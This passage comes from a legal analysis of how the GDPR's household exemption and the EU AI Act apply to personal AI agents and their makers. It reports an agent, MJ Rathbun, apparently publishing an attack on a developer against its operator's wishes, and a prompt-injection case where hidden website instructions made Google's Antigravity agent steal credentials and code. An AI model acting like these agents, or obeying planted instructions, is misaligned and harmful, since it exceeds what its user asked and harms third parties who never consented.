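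According to the AEPD, an agent's memory may also include a constantly updated profile of the user and logs of every service the agent contacted, with information about third parties who have nothing to do with the task.

Reuse is the bigger problem, because an agent's software retrieves stored facts whenever they seem relevant, whereas someone has to open a paper diary. Marta's agent might store a fact about Jonas's illness from her private correspondence in May, then use it in October to draw up a seating plan for her sports club's dinner. Courts look at the activity, so the October use may fall outside the exemption even though the original message stays inside it. This is an inference, and it is hard to apply if a single store serves both activities.

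The AEPD advises organisations to separate memory by task, so that data collected for one purpose don't turn up in another. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends memory with limits that people can inspect and erase. Both recommendations are for organisations, but a private user who keeps club business in a separate store would also find it easier to claim the exemption for the rest. Memory with no definite purpose is a legal problem in itself for a controller, who, unlike an exempt user, needs a legal basis for it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* lists finding that basis among the unanswered questions.

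### Can one instruction to thousands stay personal?

Marta asks her agent to wish all 1,200 people in her address book a happy new year. Each message contains only the recipient's own data, so the number of messages hardly matters. Then she adds, "and tell them how Jonas is doing." The agent sends 1,200 private messages about his cancer. Each looks like ordinary correspondence, but together they have much the same effect as a public post.

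No court has ruled on this. In the Jehovah's Witnesses case, the Court judged the preaching as a whole, not each note separately, which suggests that it would treat the 1,200 messages as a single activity. Legislators could exempt correspondence without setting a limit because writing letters took time and few people would have written 1,200 about a friend's health, but an agent can write that many in little time.

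Sometimes the purpose alone decides whether the exemption applies, however many people are contacted. The Working Party thought that people who use social networks to promote commercial, political or charitable goals lose the exemption. If Marta has her agent write to 5,000 residents to oppose a car park, she probably loses it because her goal is political. But the boundary is blurred, and van de Sloot wonders whether praising Emmanuel Macron's plans on Facebook is personal or political.

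Agents can also read on a large scale. Looking for a partner is a very personal purpose, and nobody would worry about a person who browses dating profiles. But an agent that screens thousands of strangers and keeps notes on each is more like the Finnish preachers. The current rulings could put it on either side of the line.

### What regulators and scholars say about private users

Regulators have said little about this because their guidance on agents is mostly for organisations. The AEPD left domestic use out of its February 2026 guide but said that it may have compliance implications too, so the omission doesn't mean that people at home are exempt. The ICO mentions a person who lets an agent make purchases up to a set amount, but the duties it then describes are for organisations.

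The Dutch authority addressed private people more directly when it warned about OpenClaw. It told users as well as organisations not to run such agents on systems with private documents or identity papers, and asked parents to check whether their children had installed them, according to PPC Land. This is security advice and does not settle who is exempt. *AI Agents Under EU Law* leaves private users out when it summarises the same warning as one about the full accountability of the "deploying organisation".

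*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that it is difficult to specify in advance what personal data an agent will process, or for what purposes. The paper discusses this in relation to the formal risk assessments that some organisations must carry out before they use an AI system. A private user has no such duty, but the problem is at least as serious at home, because the user cannot know at the outset whether the agent will stay within the exemption.

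Morel and colleagues think people who run a privacy assistant on their own devices are likely to be controllers or joint controllers, unless the exemption applies. But the assistants they consider mostly manage the user's own data and should rarely interfere with other people's rights, so the conclusion is less reassuring for a user whose agent writes about friends.

Gültekin Várkonyi tested the question by giving 15 experts from Finland, Hungary, Italy and the Netherlands a story about a woman named Julia. Julia has early Alzheimer's disease and buys a household robot connected to its maker's cloud. The robot orders her medicine and, with her son's consent, records his visits for her memory exercises. Then a leaflet about treatment for drug addiction arrives with the medicine. The company reports an 85% probability of drug use, which appears to refer to the son.

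Eleven of the experts thought the household exemption did not apply, because the robot processed data automatically. That reason is weak, since the exemption has always covered automated processing. The involvement of the company's cloud would have been a better reason to apply the GDPR, though only to the company, not to Julia.

Eight experts considered Julia a controller with some duties, such as informing visitors. The lawyers generally wanted her to share liability with the company, while the experts from data protection authorities doubted that this would work. The interviews suggested that it was almost impossible for a private person to become a controller in Italy or Finland. Fifteen opinions about a hypothetical robot don't settle the law, but they show how little even specialists agreed. One Dutch expert was sure that Julia was a controller because she had given the robot data and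 taught it to evaluate the data, but another Dutch expert disagreed.

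## If the user is exempt, what does the agent's maker owe under data protection law?

A company that runs an agent on its own servers probably has GDPR duties towards people whose data is in its users' mailboxes, even when the users are exempt. Volunteers who only publish an agent's code probably have none. If Marta runs such code at home with a downloaded model and stays within the household exemption, perhaps no one has GDPR duties for what the agent does with Jonas's data.

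### What Recital 18 says about suppliers

Under the last sentence of Recital 18, the GDPR applies to controllers or processors that "provide the means" for household activities. Chen, Edwards and colleagues illustrate this in *Who is responsible for data processing in smart homes?* with private messages on a social network. The network is not exempt, even though the people who send and receive the messages may be.

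Most agent makers are organisations, so they can't use the exemption. Chen and colleagues doubt that even an individual who contributes code independently could rely on it, because the household involved is the user's, not the contributor's.

However, the recital does not turn every supplier into a controller. It covers suppliers who are already controllers or processors, so a supplier who is neither stays outside the GDPR, like a shop that sells address books. Recital 78 supports this reading because it says that producers of products, services and applications "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account. As Chen and colleagues point out, the law would oblige producers to do this if they were all controllers.

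The maker's role therefore has to come from somewhere else. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a consultation on who is responsible for what in the AI industry, describes three possibilities when one organisation uses a model that another has developed:

- The developer is a joint controller if both organisations take part in deciding how and why the processing happens.
- It is a processor if it acts on the other's instructions and provides enough information for the other to check that it complies with the law.
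- It has no role in the processing if it merely made a product that the other organisation decided to use.

The answer can differ from one processing activity to the next. A processor may choose the hardware or the security arrangements, but a controller decides which types of data to use and from which sources.

The ICO was mostly thinking of businesses that buy AI from other businesses, but it added that a developer which offers its own model to consumers, for instance as a chatbot, will be a controller for much of the processing involved. The EDPB was more specific about exempt users in its October statement on smart glasses. It said that the provider of an AI service can be a controller when it analyses a camera image with other people in it to answer the wearer's question. An agent maker does much the same when its servers analyse Jonas's message to answer Marta's question. The statement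 is preliminary and concerns glasses, but it is the closest official guidance on a company that supplies AI to exempt users.

### Fan pages and Like buttons

The Court of Justice has read "controller" broadly since its 2014 Google Spain judgment, where it held that people needed "effective and complete protection". It decided in that case that Google was a controller of the personal data in its search results, even though other people had published the pages.

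In Wirtschaftsakademie (2018), the Court held that an educational body was a joint controller with Facebook because it had created a fan page and set criteria for Facebook's visitor statistics. It added that joint controllers need not be equally responsible, because they may be involved at different stages and to different degrees.

The Court applied the idea of stages more strictly in Fashion ID (2019). An online clothing retailer had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button made visitors' browsers send data to Facebook. The retailer knew this and had a decisive influence on the transfer, which would not have happened without the button. Both companies profited, because the retailer's products became more visible on Facebook and Facebook could use the data for its own commercial purposes. The retailer was therefore a joint controller for collecting the data and sending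 it to Facebook. After that, as *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025) puts it, the two companies went back to their separate roles. The Court thought the retailer could not have determined what Facebook did with the data later.

Neither the educational body nor the retailer needed access to the data to be a joint controller. An agent maker therefore can't escape responsibility just by showing that its staff never read Marta's mail.

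In both cases, the Court had to decide whether a small user of a big company's tool shared that company's responsibility. Nobody doubted that Facebook was a controller. With agents, the question is usually whether the company that supplies the tool shares responsibility for what the user does with it. The division into stages should work here too. Suppose Marta's agent sends Jonas's message to the maker's servers, stores a note about his illness and drafts a reply. Marta then copies a sentence from the draft into a chat with her sister. The maker influenced everything up to the draft, but not the chat. If the agent had posted the sentence publicly because the maker had made posts public by default, the maker would have influenced that stage as well.

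This division of responsibility can be artificial. In *A Matter of (Joint) control?*, a study of Google Assistant, van Mil and Quintais (2022) point out that the retailer in Fashion ID presumably cared less about sending data to Facebook than about the publicity it would get afterwards. An agent maker could similarly say it is responsible only for reading and drafting, while attracting customers by promising that the agent will send and publish. Van Mil and Quintais sympathise with a wider view of responsibility but accept that the Court's narrower one is the law.

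### Does a maker organise what its users' agents do?

The Jehovah's Witnesses community was a joint controller because it organised, coordinated and encouraged its members' preaching. An agent maker does some of the same things. It decides which accounts the agent can connect to and what goes into its memory, and writes the default instructions. Its advertising may encourage people to connect their mailboxes. This is closer direction than the Finnish preachers got from maps and magazine articles.

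The comparison is weaker when it comes to purpose, because the community shared its preachers' aim, while an agent maker wants to make money and has no interest in whether Jonas comes to a party. If making money from a tool were enough, a phone manufacturer would be a joint controller of its customers' calls. Fashion ID shows that a commercial interest can count, but in that case Facebook profited from the data itself. A maker that trains its models on users' messages is in a similar position, while one that only charges a monthly fee gains less from any particular message.

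Chen and colleagues offer a more precise way to compare the parties. They distinguish four kinds of control in a smart home:

- Whoever designs the system has schematic control, because they determine how its parts store and exchange data.
- Device manufacturers have input control over which data the devices collect.
- The developers of apps and drivers have interpretative control, because they determine how the system turns data into decisions.
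- The householder has operational control over which functions are switched on.

Marta has operational control of her agent. But she gives it a goal, and the software and model turn that goal into steps, so interpretative control matters far more than it does with a thermostat. The agent maker and the model developer share most of that interpretative control. This suggests that a company that hosts an agent has considerable influence over how the agent uses Jonas's data, even if Marta chose the task.

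OpenClaw's makers also had schematic and some interpretative control when they wrote the software, but they can't reach the copies on other people's machines. A court could still find that they organise the processing, because this doesn't require access to the data. Chen and colleagues ask how such a developer could then respond to someone who wants to see or delete data it can't reach. Google Spain offers a partial answer, as the Court expected Google to comply only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". For volunteers who publish code, that might mean providing safe default settings and prompt security fixes, but not answering Jonas's letters.

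### Three ways to supply an agent

The table assumes that Marta is exempt. It compares a hosted agent whose maker uses the data for its own purposes, a hosted agent whose maker acts only on instructions, and open-source software run at home. The open-source case has two rows because the user can rent a model or download one.

| Set-up | Likely role of the suppliers | Who has GDPR duties for Jonas's data? |
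|---|---|---|
| Hosted, and the maker uses the data for its own ends | Controller for those uses, and probably for running the agent | The maker |
| Hosted, and the maker acts only on instructions | Processor according to the contract, but arguably a controller | The maker, though perhaps only the duties of a processor |
| Software at home with a rented model | Agent maker: probably none. Model developer: controller or processor for the text it receives | The model developer, for that text only |
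| Software at home with a downloaded model | Probably none | Probably nobody |

**The maker uses the data for its own purposes.** This is the easiest case. According to MLex's *Influence on data of companies working with AI is key* (2026), Sweden's data protection authority considers a company a controller if it fine-tunes a model with personal data on its own initiative. If it does so on a customer's instructions, it may be a processor. The ICO likewise thinks a processor can't simply reuse a customer's inputs to train its own base model.

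A maker that trains on Marta's mailbox therefore needs its own legal ground for using Jonas's message. Marta may have agreed to the training, but Jonas has not. In October 2026, Norway's data protection authority fined the advertising company Xandr €8.6 million in a case about the dating app Grindr. Xandr had relied on consent that Grindr collected from its users, which turned out to be invalid. The authority said each joint controller must check for itself that consent is valid and covers its own processing, according to the summary republished by Europrivacy (2026). Grindr had at least asked its users for consent, whereas nobody has asked Jonas.

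The maker could instead rely on a legitimate interest of its own. Even joint controllers must each have one, as *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) explains. That might be enough for a message about the weather, but not for news of Jonas's cancer. The exceptions that allow the use of health data do not include a general one for legitimate interests, according to *Designing and Developing AI Technologies*, an EU-hosted training text for data protection professionals. Since almost any mailbox contains something about somebody's health, a maker that wants to train on mail has to filter such messages out or find another exception.

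The maker would also have to tell Jonas that it is processing his data. The EDPB accepts in a consultation draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), that a company which collects training data from the web may not have to inform people individually if this would take disproportionate effort. An agent maker could make the same argument about contacting everyone its users correspond with. But the guidelines concern public web pages, and people expect far more privacy in a letter to a friend.

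The rules on AI training may soon loosen. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that the member states support changes to the GDPR that would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a basis for AI training and remove the unconditional right to object. On 4 December, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said it had been in contact in recent weeks with several global technology companies, for which it is the lead EU regulator, about AI agents and the training of related models.

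**The maker acts only on instructions.** Suppose instead that the company promises never to train on Marta's data and to delete everything when she closes her account. It would probably call itself a processor. According to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), processors must follow a considerable part of the GDPR, but the controller is in principle responsible if they break it. Marta would be the controller, and she is exempt. Jonas could expect the company to keep his message secure, but he would have nobody to ask for a copy of what the agent had stored about him.

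Recital 18 mentions processors as well as controllers, which suggests that a company could be a processor for an exempt person. But it is doubtful that an agent maker fits that description. A processor follows documented instructions, and "organise a summer party" contains no instruction about Jonas's health. Marta also had no say in the contract and has no practical way to check what happens on the company's servers. The ICO advises organisations in a similar position to recognise that they don't control some of the processing and to identify who does, often the developer.

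The AEPD's view that such companies are typically processors makes more sense when the customer is a business. An employer can negotiate terms, ask for documentation and choose another supplier if the answers are poor. *AI Agents Under EU Law* says that a provider running an agent for a business must document whether it is a controller, joint controller or processor, and that this is a legal question, not a technical one. When the customer is a consumer, the company is likely to decide its role alone, and it has an obvious interest in choosing the one with the fewest duties. A company that hosts an agent for consumers seems better described as a controller, but no court has ruled on this.

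The way regulators classify companies could also create a gap in responsibility. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority said that requests about a chatbot's inputs and outputs should go to whoever deploys the chatbot, not to the provider of the model. Lokke Moerel and Marijn Storm, two lawyers writing for the IAPP, noted that if this also applied to consumer chatbots, the consumer would usually be exempt and the provider would have no duty to respond, so nobody would have to answer the third party.

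If Marta runs open-source software at home but rents the model, the model's developer has duties as a controller or processor for the text it receives. Under the reasoning in Fashion ID, the developer should not be responsible for the memory files on her computer.

If she downloads the model, no supplier receives anything. The ICO thinks that those who adapt an openly available model and run it on their own computers will probably decide its purposes independently of the developer. The developer is still a controller for training the model. If the model itself contains personal data, releasing it is also processing, and nobody can undo it. But these duties concern the people in the training data and do not cover a message that Jonas wrote long after the developer published the model.

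As long as Marta is exempt, nobody has a GDPR duty to tell Jonas about the agent, secure its memory or show him what it contains. This is less worrying if his message never leaves her computer, because no company can train on it or leak it. Chen and colleagues would welcome more processing at home for this reason. But an agent that runs at home can still email the news of his cancer to a dozen mutual friends, and Jonas would have no GDPR claim against anyone.

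If the agent publishes the news on an open website, Marta loses the exemption and the gap closes. She would probably be the only controller, with all the duties a company would have.

### What a hosted agent's maker would owe the third party

If the company that hosts Marta's agent is a controller, it has to inform Jonas. The EDPB says that suppliers of smart glasses should not rely on the wearer to inform people, and it suggests bright lights or sounds that show when the glasses are recording. An agent that answers mail could add a notice to each reply. This would not help if the agent only reads mail, because Jonas would never receive anything from it. He would also have no reason to look for a general notice on the company's website, though one would be easy to provide.

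Jonas could also ask the company to give him a copy of his data or delete it. Moerel and Storm report that the main chatbot providers already have channels for these requests. A request about an agent is more awkward because the company would have to search Marta's mailbox and might reveal her private correspondence to Jonas. The English courts have let controllers withhold information to protect other people, and the company would probably need to do so here. It could confirm that the agent's memory contains a note about his illness without handing over what Marta wrote to her sister about him.

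Design may matter more to Jonas than either of these rights. *Designing and Developing AI Technologies* explains that controllers must deal with risks when they choose the means of processing, not only once data arrive. For an agent maker, this could mean building an agent that asks before it publishes anything about a named person, posts to the smallest suitable group by default, and keeps health information out of its long-term memory. Any of these measures might have stopped the post about Jonas without him needing to know that the agent existed.

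### Lessons from voice assistants and smart homes

Before agents became popular, Van Mil and Quintais studied similar questions using the example of Alice, who has a Google speaker at home. When she asks it what the GDPR is, Google is the only controller. When she asks for a song on Spotify, Google and Spotify are joint controllers for collecting her request and passing it on, but each is solely responsible for what it does with the data afterwards.

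If Alice's flatmate Bob then asks for a different song, Van Mil and Quintais conclude that Alice becomes a joint controller of his data, because she chose the device and left it on standby. The household exemption would arguably protect her. It probably would not protect her if Bob used the assistant to post his taste in music on a public Instagram account, or if Alice ran errands with the assistant active on her phone and it recorded bystanders.

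They consider this result undesirable. Alice can tell Bob little more than that his data go elsewhere, and she probably can't retrieve all the data if he asks. Without the exemption, she could avoid being a joint controller only by turning off the speaker. They prefer a test proposed by the legal scholar Michèle Finck, under which a controller must have real influence over the data and the software. Choosing a service or making someone else's processing possible would not be enough.

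Their conclusion about Google applies well to hosted agents. Google Assistant played the song Alice named, whereas an agent may choose whom to write to and what to say, so its maker has more influence over the result. Their conclusion about Alice is harder to apply. Marta has given her agent years of other people's messages and standing permission to act on them, which is a much bigger decision than leaving a speaker on. In addition, Bob spoke to the device himself, while Jonas doesn't know the agent exists.

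Finck's test would, oddly, make people more likely to be controllers if they run agents at home. If Marta subscribed to a cloud service, she would probably not be a controller, because she would only have chosen the service. If she ran the software herself to keep her friends' messages away from companies, she would have real control over the data and the tools, and only the household exemption would protect her.

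Chen and colleagues studied two research projects meant to make homes safer. Databox stores and analyses personal data at home instead of in the cloud, and Defence Against Dark Artefacts watches a home network for devices that behave suspiciously. Chen and colleagues worried that because the Court interprets joint control broadly and the exemption narrowly, both the developers and the householders would be controllers, which would discourage people from using technology that protects privacy.

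A personal agent on a home computer can produce the opposite result, with no controller under the GDPR. Both problems are caused by what Chen and colleagues call an "all-or-nothing mechanism", in which a householder or volunteer developer has either the duties of a controller or none. The Court has said that joint controllers can have different degrees of responsibility, but this helps only after a court has found that they are controllers.

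### Can a company pass responsibility to its users?

In May 2024, the European Data Protection Board's taskforce on ChatGPT said that a company should not use its terms and conditions to make users responsible for ensuring that what they type complies with the GDPR. A company that offers a chatbot to the public must expect that people will sooner or later enter personal data, and it can't then argue that users were not supposed to. The taskforce based this on the GDPR's principle of fairness, under which "there should be no risk transfer" from a company to the people the law protects.

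This argument is stronger for agents, because a chatbot user might enter personal data, but a user who connects a mailbox certainly provides it, and does so at the maker's invitation. Other regulators have taken a similar position. The AEPD's list of threats posed by agents includes shifting all responsibility to the user or a human supervisor. The EDPB said in its press release on smart glasses that producers and providers who are controllers cannot "transfer their obligations to users". Richard Nevinson of the ICO said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

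The principle has two limits. The taskforce was particularly concerned about inputs that become part of a model and then reach other users, not about everything a person does with a chatbot's answer. Fairness is a duty of controllers, so although it can stop a controller from passing on its responsibility, it doesn't make anyone else a controller. It would not help Jonas against volunteers who published code and never received his data.

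Makers can answer that the user chooses the task and sees the data. Only Marta knows whether Jonas's illness is a secret or he has already told everyone. A company that had to check every message for secrets would need to read her mail more closely, which would do little to protect anyone's privacy. If she tells the agent to send the news to 12 friends, she has decided to tell them, much as if she had written the email herself.

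That is a good answer for tasks the user has clearly specified. It is much weaker for things the user never decided, such as how long the agent remembers Jonas's illness or which audience it picks by default. The user also doesn't always see the data. Marta may read only a summary, while the company's servers process every message in full. The maker can strongly influence even an explicit choice. Matt Robb chose "Allow Always" for his Facebook listing, but Meta decided whether to offer that option and how clearly to explain it.

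Terms of service can't settle who is responsible. The ICO says a contract does not necessarily determine whether a company is a controller, because that depends on who really influences the processing. The Article 29 Working Party thought that naming a party without actual control as the controller would have no effect. A clause that makes the user responsible for everything the agent does, like GitHub's for machine accounts, may matter in a dispute between the user and the company, or give the company a reason to close the account.

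Jonas has not agreed to any such clause. If Marta and the maker are joint controllers, he can exercise his GDPR rights against either of them, regardless of their contract, as van Mil and Quintais explain. If Marta is exempt and the maker is a controller, he can exercise them against the maker. If she runs everything at home, the software's licence may also disclaim responsibility, but this makes little difference to his GDPR rights because the software's developers probably had no GDPR duties towards him.

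## Does the EU AI Act fill the gap left by exempt users?

The EU AI Act fills only a small part of the gap. It exempts most private users, apparently even when they publish to the whole world, whereas the GDPR does not exempt people who do that. Agent makers have duties under the Act, and since August 2026 these have included designing agents so that people know they are dealing with AI. But the Act's stricter rules may not cover general personal assistants, and no rule in it would clearly have prevented the attack on Scott Shambaugh.

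### The Act's own exemption

The AI Act became law in August 2024. It treats AI systems much like other products, so most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system (or has it developed) and supplies it under their own name. For a personal agent, this is usually the agent maker. The deployer, the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority, has fewer duties.

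Without an exemption, Marta would probably be a deployer, even though the agent chose its own steps. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that authority over a system means deciding what to use it for and how, and doesn't require technical control.

The AI Act's definition of deployer in Article 3(4) leaves out anyone who uses AI in a "personal non-professional activity". Article 2(10) also exempts natural persons from deployers' obligations when they use AI "in the course of a purely personal, non-professional activity". The Commission considers an activity professional if someone regularly makes money from it or does it as part of a business, job or freelance work.

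The exemption removes only the user's duties. If Marta puts a deepfake on her family's Christmas card, she does not have to label it, but the provider of the software must still mark the picture as artificial in a way that computers can read.

### Exempt under one law and bound by the other

The GDPR exempts a "purely personal or household activity", and the AI Act exempts a "purely personal, non-professional" one. But the Court of Justice judges the GDPR exemption mainly by who can see the data and whether the activity reaches outside the home, while the Commission judges the AI Act exemption mainly by whether the activity involves money or work. The Commission's examples of exempt use include people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media.

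Someone who publishes to the world without pay can therefore be exempt under the AI Act and a controller under the GDPR. If the operator of MJ Rathbun lived in the EU, they would probably be in this position, because the project was an unpaid hobby with a public blog. František Ryneš would be too if his camera had used AI to recognise faces.

The Court of Justice might not accept the Commission's reading, since the guidelines are not binding and the Court has given great weight to the word "purely" in the GDPR. The Commission itself says that a user must act in both a personal and a non-professional capacity, so there is some doubt about whether unpaid activities that are hardly personal, such as a political campaign, are exempt. Still, the AI Act does not mention the household, so the Court would find it harder to reason from the private setting of the home, as it did in Ryneš.

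Most users would take on few duties if they lost this exemption. If a system is not high-risk, its deployer mainly has to label deepfakes and certain published texts, and tell people when it uses AI to recognise their emotions or sort them by biometric traits. A text needs a label if it informs the public on a matter of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility for it. The Commission does use an audience test here. It counts a text as published if a fairly large, indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, but not if it stays in a small closed group.

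If MJ Rathbun's operator had counted as a deployer, they would at most have had to label the attack as AI-generated, and only if a dispute over rejected code is a matter of public interest. Shambaugh already knew that an AI agent had written the attack.

### What agents have to disclose

Agent makers' disclosure duties are more useful to third parties. Under Article 50(1), which has applied since 2 August 2026, the maker, or "provider", of an AI system that interacts directly with people must design it so that those people know it is AI. The European Commission applies this to agents that manage correspondence, make bookings or negotiate. If the provider cannot predict whom an agent will deal with, the agent has to identify itself as AI wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. A label at the top of an email would be enough, unlike a sentence in the terms and conditions.

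This would help Jonas somewhat, because the agent's kind reply to his message would have to disclose that it came from an AI. He could then ask Marta not to give the agent access to information about his illness. But he would find out only after he had sent the news, and he wouldn't find out at all if the agent read his message without answering, or if Marta properly reviewed the reply and sent it herself.

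In its guidelines, the Commission also expects an agent to disclose on whose behalf it acts, which is information Shambaugh lacked. However, Article 50(1) only requires that people know they are interacting with AI, so an agent maker could dispute the additional demand.

Under Article 50(2), text that an agent writes for people must also carry a machine-readable mark, and the provider must offer a way to detect it. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply. The mark could help a victim prove that software wrote an accusation, but it would not identify the person who ran the software.

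Anyone affected can complain to the national authorities that supervise AI products. Providers who break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

Article 50 also covers open-source agents, but the Commission says it doesn't cover open-source components that are not AI systems in themselves. OpenClaw can do little until someone connects it to a model, so its makers could argue that they only publish a component. The user who puts the parts together might then be the provider. Article 2(10) exempts private people only from deployers' duties, so a hobbyist could have a provider's duty to make the agent identify itself. Legislators probably didn't intend this, but the wording seems to allow it.

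### Is a personal assistant high-risk?

The Act's most demanding duties, such as risk management and human oversight, apply to high-risk systems. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a system is high-risk if it is intended as a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or for a listed purpose, such as employment decisions, credit scoring or insurance pricing. Answering mail and posting news are not listed purposes. A personal assistant is also unlikely to be a safety component, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes systems that only provide user assistance or convenience.

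*Regulating AI Agents* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its maker clearly excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and other materials. Under the draft, an agent maker could not keep a general assistant out of this category with a bare disclaimer if those materials suggest that such uses are feasible.

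If the maker of Marta's agent advertises that it can rank job applicants, the maker might have to build in human oversight, which could also protect Jonas. If the maker consistently excludes such uses, the agent probably stays outside the high-risk rules, even though it handles news of Jonas's cancer. Approval prompts don't change this, because human involvement doesn't affect the classification under the draft guidelines, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains.

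The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Duties for the models underneath

Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, must tell agent makers what their models can and cannot do. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks whose effects on the EU market or society are significant and can spread widely. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to do this and lists four risks that these developers must always consider: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

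These duties apply no matter who uses the model, so the exemption for private users does not weaken them. The code also requires developers to test models with tools attached, as in an agent. But one false accusation is very unlikely to be a systemic risk, and privacy is not on the code's list.

The table shows the status of each rule in December 2026 and what effect it would have if a private user's agent published an accusation without being asked to.

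| Rule | Who must comply? | When does it apply? | Effect on the accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Providers and deployers | Already | Probably none |
| Ban on making sexual images without consent | Providers and deployers | Since 2 December 2026 | None, unless the post includes such an image |
| Systemic risk duties | Developers of the most capable models | Already | Indirect, through testing and safer models |
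| Disclosure that an agent is AI | Agent makers | Since 2 August 2026 | Helps people who exchange messages with the agent |
| Machine-readable marks | Agent makers | Since 2 August 2026; 2 December for older systems | Helps prove that software wrote the post |
| Labels on deepfakes and public-interest texts | Deployers, but not private users | Since 2 August 2026 | None |
| High-risk duties | Mostly providers | From December 2027 | None, unless the agent is high-risk |

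### Five problems with agents

*Regulating AI Agents*, by Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, argues that the AI Act covers agents in principle but fits them badly. The Act's drafters assumed that a system has clear limits when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each duty has an obvious owner. The paper tests the Act against problems of performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight. A shorter article by Gardhouse and Oueslati, *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (2026), gives the attack on Shambaugh as an example of an agent going rogue, so it is fair to test their argument on that case.

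**Performance.** The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust. Accuracy is hard to measure when a task has no single right answer, and the Act treats robustness mainly as resistance to technical faults, with backups and fail-safes. According to the paper, the Act's performance rules largely don't cover systems that pursue goals in unintended ways. The MJ Rathbun case supports that view because the agent kept working and, by its operator's account, did its assigned blogging in a way the operator never wanted.

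If the operator secretly ordered the attack, it was misuse. The Act leaves most of the prevention of misuse to model developers, whose safeguards work best against a single harmful request. But an agent can divide an attack into steps that look harmless, such as reading someone's past contributions and searching the web for their name, and the purpose is clear only in the finished post.

**Privacy.** The main concern in the paper is that agents carry information from one part of life into another, as Marta's agent did with Jonas's illness. The AI Act leaves the protection of personal data mostly to the GDPR, which does not bind the user when the household exemption applies.

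The paper's equity concerns are who can afford good agents and whether agents treat people fairly. Neither has much to do with an accusation against one person.

The Act requires high-risk systems to have a way to stop them. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that agents may act too fast for this and may do things that nobody can undo. Shambaugh's case supports only the second objection. Nobody could make readers forget the post, but the operator had days in which to stop the agent, and a way to stop it is little use if nobody has a duty to do so.

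The paper describes the light duties of deployers of high-risk systems as worrying, because deployers may have the most control over an agent's tools and permissions. A private user has no duties under the Act.

Gardhouse and Oueslati's detailed analysis concerns agents that are high-risk and run on the most capable models. For an ordinary personal assistant, the gap is wider than they suggest, because most of the provisions they criticise do not apply. They want technical standards for high-risk agents and official guidance for developers of the most capable models. Better guidance might make those models safer for everyone, but the standards would not bind the maker of an assistant that isn't high-risk.

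### Between product safety and cybersecurity

*AI Agents Under EU Law*, a guide for companies, makes a more practical argument. The AI Act does not define an agent. The paper considers this omission deliberate and argues that the legal duties attached to an agent depend on where it works, what it does to the outside world and whose rights this affects. It therefore advises providers to start by listing all of the agent's actions, data flows and connected systems, and everyone it affects.

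This advice is sensible for a company's refund agent but much harder to follow for a personal one. The maker of Marta's agent doesn't know which accounts she will connect or who writes to her. The maker could at least list the types of action the agent can take and add a safeguard to those, such as publishing a post, that can affect people who have never heard of the agent.

The paper recommends enforcing such limits outside the model. The rules in MJ Rathbun's personality file were text that the model could fail to follow. An approval step built into the publishing tool would not have depended on the model's behaviour.

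The paper also concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour changes in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. Under product law, a product normally has to be acceptable when it goes on sale, and a substantial modification means it has to be assessed again. It is difficult to tell when an agent that adapts as it runs has been substantially modified. For example, MJ Rathbun's operator could not date parts of the agent's personality file. But that agent was probably not high-risk, so the requirements would not have applied to it.

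Cybersecurity law does not close this gap. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, and a high-risk AI system that meets them generally satisfies the AI Act's security requirements too. Such rules matter when a stranger takes over an agent. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an incident in which attackers made Google's Antigravity agent steal login details and code by hiding instructions in a website. But nobody appears to have hacked MJ Rathbun, which used the accounts and tools its operator had given it.

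An agent that is secure, outside the high-risk category and free of technical faults can therefore still publish a false accusation, and its maker may have broken none of these product rules. *AI Agents Under EU Law* noted in April 2026 that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The Commission's July guidelines have since explained how agents should identify themselves, but not what they may publish about other people.

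### Do the existing rules reach the most serious harm?

A more optimistic view is that the Act concentrates on the worst harm and leaves smaller disputes to other laws. The Commission has confirmed that the Act fully covers agents even without defining them, according to ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026). *AI Agents Fall Under Existing AI System and GPAI Rules*, an online summary, adds that the bans on harmful manipulation already apply to agents and that a model's autonomy and tool use can count towards classifying it as a systemic risk.

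This is a good argument for acting on the model. A developer that trains a model not to write personal attacks protects people from every agent that runs on it, including agents run by exempt users. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt accept that some risks are best handled in the model. If MJ Rathbun acted alone, better training might well have prevented the attack, since nothing in the agent's personality file called for one.

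But harm can be serious for one person without being systemic. Jonas's colleagues learning about his cancer will not affect the EU market. The manipulation ban probably would not help Shambaugh either, because it covers AI that distorts people's behaviour in harmful ways, and he did not change his decision.

The new ban on sexual images comes closer to protecting individuals. It has applied since 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. Providers may not supply a system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards.

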